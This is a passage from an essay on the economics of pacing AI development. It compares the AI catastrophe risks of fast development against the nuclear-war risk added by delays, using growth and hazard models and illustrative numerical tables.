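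Shulman also pointed out that even the largest country contains only a small part of the world's population, so it pays the full cost of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit. Its politicians may also care more about the next election than about a small risk of disaster. He argued that if people could solve these problems, they could have both high consumption and very low risk. If they can't, fear of falling behind may keep them spending on dangerous technology however rich they become.

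The history of nuclear arsenals fits Shulman's account. Most of the reduction in warheads since the peak came after the Cold War eased, and the total is set to rise again as relations worsen. The world economy grew during both the build-up and the reductions, so wealth alone explains little of the change. AI companies face a similar choice, since each can spend its growing revenue on safety or on keeping up with competitors.

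Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy can weaken or reverse their result, but they think slowing technology lowers total risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They also cite evidence that present policy is far from ideal. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies doing much more, even without special concern for distant generations. This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that richer governments will solve the problem in time, though it doesn't prove that slowing down would help.

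### When AI advances alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard moves forward together. They give their own example of how an unbalanced one can be disastrous:

hazard = *A* × *x*, where *x* = (1 + *t*)^(−2)

Here *A* is dangerous technology, and *x* stands for policies and tools that make people steadily safer but don't arrive any sooner when technology speeds up. Suppose *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^*k*, so a larger *k* means faster growth. When *k* is below 1, cumulative risk is 1/(1 − *k*).

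| Growth of dangerous technology | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 1 | 37% |
| Slow (*k* = 0.5) | 2 | 14% |
| Fast (*k* = 1.5) | infinite | 0% |

In this example, safety improves fast enough under slow growth to leave some chance of survival, but fast growth makes catastrophe certain because the danger grows faster than the protection. Stopping the dangerous technology gives the best odds of survival, because the protective tools keep improving anyway.

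Faster AI would probably fall between this example and a balanced acceleration. It would bring some protection sooner, but it can't do much to speed up submarine construction or agreement on inspections.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes missile submarines easy to find ten years from now, and navies complete a replacement five years later. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year while the submarines are exposed, the total risk over those five years is 4.9%. If faster AI development brings the breakthrough in five years, but the replacement is still 15 years away, the exposure lasts ten years and the total risk is 9.6%. If both arrived five years sooner, the exposure would still last five years.

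So a result about all technology doesn't automatically apply to AI. Anyone using it to defend faster AI has to show that the protective technologies and policies would speed up too, which seems unlikely for nuclear weapons.

### Danger from the step itself

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model transition risk. For this kind of risk, the effect of speed depends on whether moving faster makes each step more dangerous. They represent this with an exponent, *ζ* (zeta), making the yearly hazard proportional to *Ȧ*^*ζ*.

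Suppose a set of new technologies takes ten years to develop and carries a 9.5% risk. Developing them in five years has these effects:

| How yearly hazard responds to doubled speed | *ζ* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 41% | 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Doubles | 1 | 9.5% |
| Quadruples | 2 | 18.1% |

In the middle row, the danger per year doubles but lasts half as long, so speed does not change the total risk. Charles Jones's models of risky technology work this way. A planner in his 2024 model may still choose to stop before the most advanced and dangerous technology, even though moving faster towards that point would not change the total risk.

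AI seems more likely to resemble the last row. Developers who move twice as fast have half as long to test each system and to learn from the previous one. Good policy could offset this, because a planner has more reason to spend on safety when development is faster and more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that with such policy, speed can lower total risk even when *ζ* is somewhat above 1. But they warn that their formula overstates how easily one precaution can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new germs protects against germs from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety work includes both kinds of precaution, since a new alignment method might work for many models but companies still have to test each one.

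In the 2020 discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, Trammell guessed that existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate accounted for most of the current danger. By that guess, if the hazard was 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it only to about 0.8%. Research in 2026 is much more dangerous because several companies are trying to build superintelligence, so stopping it would remove a larger share of the danger than Trammell's guess suggests.

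### The safest speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner revised their paper in December 2025. They now conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

When haste makes each step more dangerous, the safest rate has an upper limit. That rate stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk, according to a passage from the new version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives. 2PM's conclusion that slowing down usually makes civilisation more likely to fail doesn't follow, because the safest rate can be above zero and still far below the current one.

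Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the present pace, building it at that pace carries a 10% risk, and other dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Suppose also that halving the pace halves the AI risk, which corresponds to *ζ* = 2. Adding the two risks gives an approximate total of 11% at the present pace. The total is lowest, at about 6%, if development takes 32 years, so the safest option in this example is to continue at less than a third of the present pace rather than stop.

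If the other dangers posed a risk of 1% a year, the present pace would be safest. At 2% a year, going about 40% faster would be safer. These are very high rates for events as bad as extinction, and nuclear war poses that much risk only if nearly every nuclear war would be that bad. This result agrees with the simpler model of when to build.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) finds that a planner acting for humanity would pay heavily to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop AI that can replace all human labour. The main exception is when people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they get richer, because the possible gains may then outweigh the risk. These results support large safety budgets, but they can't settle how long to wait, because they don't include a nuclear risk that grows with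 delay.

### A delay near the end of development

Gan's model of a leading AI company is closer to the decisions governments now face. It covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it dominates top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research.

The danger in this model is an irreversible loss of human control. Training a stronger AI model creates a one-time risk (a step hazard), while operating the current one creates a risk that lasts as long as people use it (a state hazard). Slowing down without doing any safety research therefore makes AI more dangerous, because people take the same steps but spend longer using risky AI models.

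Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In that example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Regulation would reduce that chance to 40%. Gan represents the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates that to match that reduction, each month of research would have to remove 8.3% of all later danger. The 8.3% figure is derived from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it is not independent evidence that a pause would work so well.

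In this scenario, the risk of pausing depends heavily on when the company does it. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A year's pause at the beginning adds less than two percentage points of risk from the existing model. A company that paused just before the end and kept its model running would face a more than 40% chance of catastrophe in the first month alone. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause is therefore much riskier if operating a powerful system is dangerous in itself.

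In Gan's more ambitious plan, the company devotes all its computing power to safety for a year, then follows the development path it would have followed at full speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research, down from half, and can put the rest into safety. The plan delays every stage by a year and leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

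The plan keeps AI risk below Gan's limit only if safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes. Below 57%, no plan can meet both that limit and a maximum delay of one year. Governments would then have to accept either more danger from AI or a longer delay, which would bring more exposure to nuclear war and a greater chance that a rival takes the lead.

The AI Futures Project's example limit would let each company incur an existential risk of 1% a month. If three companies ran at that limit for a year, the total risk would be about 30%. The median nuclear expert put the yearly risk of a nuclear catastrophe much lower, at 0.24%.

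A year's pause might also be worthwhile under much less alarming assumptions. If the risk at full speed were 10% and safety research worked as well as in the scenario, the pause would cut the risk to about 3.8%. If research were only a tenth as productive, the risk would still fall by about 0.75 percentage points. That reduction is smaller than Rodriguez's estimate of a 1.1% chance of some nuclear war during the year, but three times the experts' estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe.

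### The nuclear price of real proposals

We can use the same rates to estimate how much nuclear risk would come from the delays people have proposed. Rodriguez's 1.1% a year covers any nuclear war, while the experts' 0.24% covers wars that kill at least 10 million people. The table shows the most risk each delay could add at those rates, which is the risk if superintelligence would have ended the danger on the day it arrived.

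| Delay | Added chance of any nuclear war | Added chance of nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (the maximum in Gan's scenario) | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| 2 years (the longer end of Amodei's "year or two") | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 years (Wagner's proposal) | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| 14 years (from 2026 to 2040) | 14.3% | 3.3% |

The last row describes the AI Futures Project's plan only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately. If it would otherwise arrive in 2029, waiting until 2040 is an 11-year delay, which carries a nuclear risk of 11.5% or 2.6%, depending on the annual rate used. At 0.8% a year, the rate the experts might give if Russia and NATO were fighting, a two-year delay would add a 1.6% chance of nuclear catastrophe, and a 14-year delay would add 10.6%.

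To judge whether a delay is worth its price, suppose that the risk from AI is now 10%, the median in the latest large survey of AI researchers, and that nuclear war has a chance of 1.1% a year. AI risk would have to fall below these levels for the delay to improve humanity's odds:

| Delay | If every nuclear war is final | If each war destroys 5% of future value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.0% | 9.95% |
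| 2 years | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| 10 years | impossible | 9.5% |
| 14 years | impossible | 9.3% |

If safety work lowers AI risk at a rate of 10% a year, two years reduce it to 8.2%. That narrowly fails the test if every nuclear war is final, but passes easily if most wars leave a future worth having. Fourteen years reduce the risk to 2.5%, far below the required 9.3%. Even at a rate of 1% a year, 14 years would reduce it to 8.7%. A long delay therefore needs very little safety progress to benefit humanity's long-term future, though it still carries a substantial chance of a terrible war.

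These figures fall by about half if superintelligence would only halve the nuclear risk. They are also lower if governments would take years to accept the system's help, because the nuclear risk would continue during those years even if no one delayed the system.

Speed may itself raise the risk of nuclear war, in which case a slower path can be safer despite taking longer. Suppose that a race would produce superintelligence in three years, with a 2% yearly risk of nuclear war because each side fears what the other is about to build. An agreed slowdown would take ten years but keep the risk at 0.5% a year. The chance of war is then 5.9% during the race and 4.9% during the slowdown, before counting any reduction in AI risk. But if quarrels over cheating raised the yearly risk during the slowdown to 1%, the chance of war would be 9.6%, higher than during the race.
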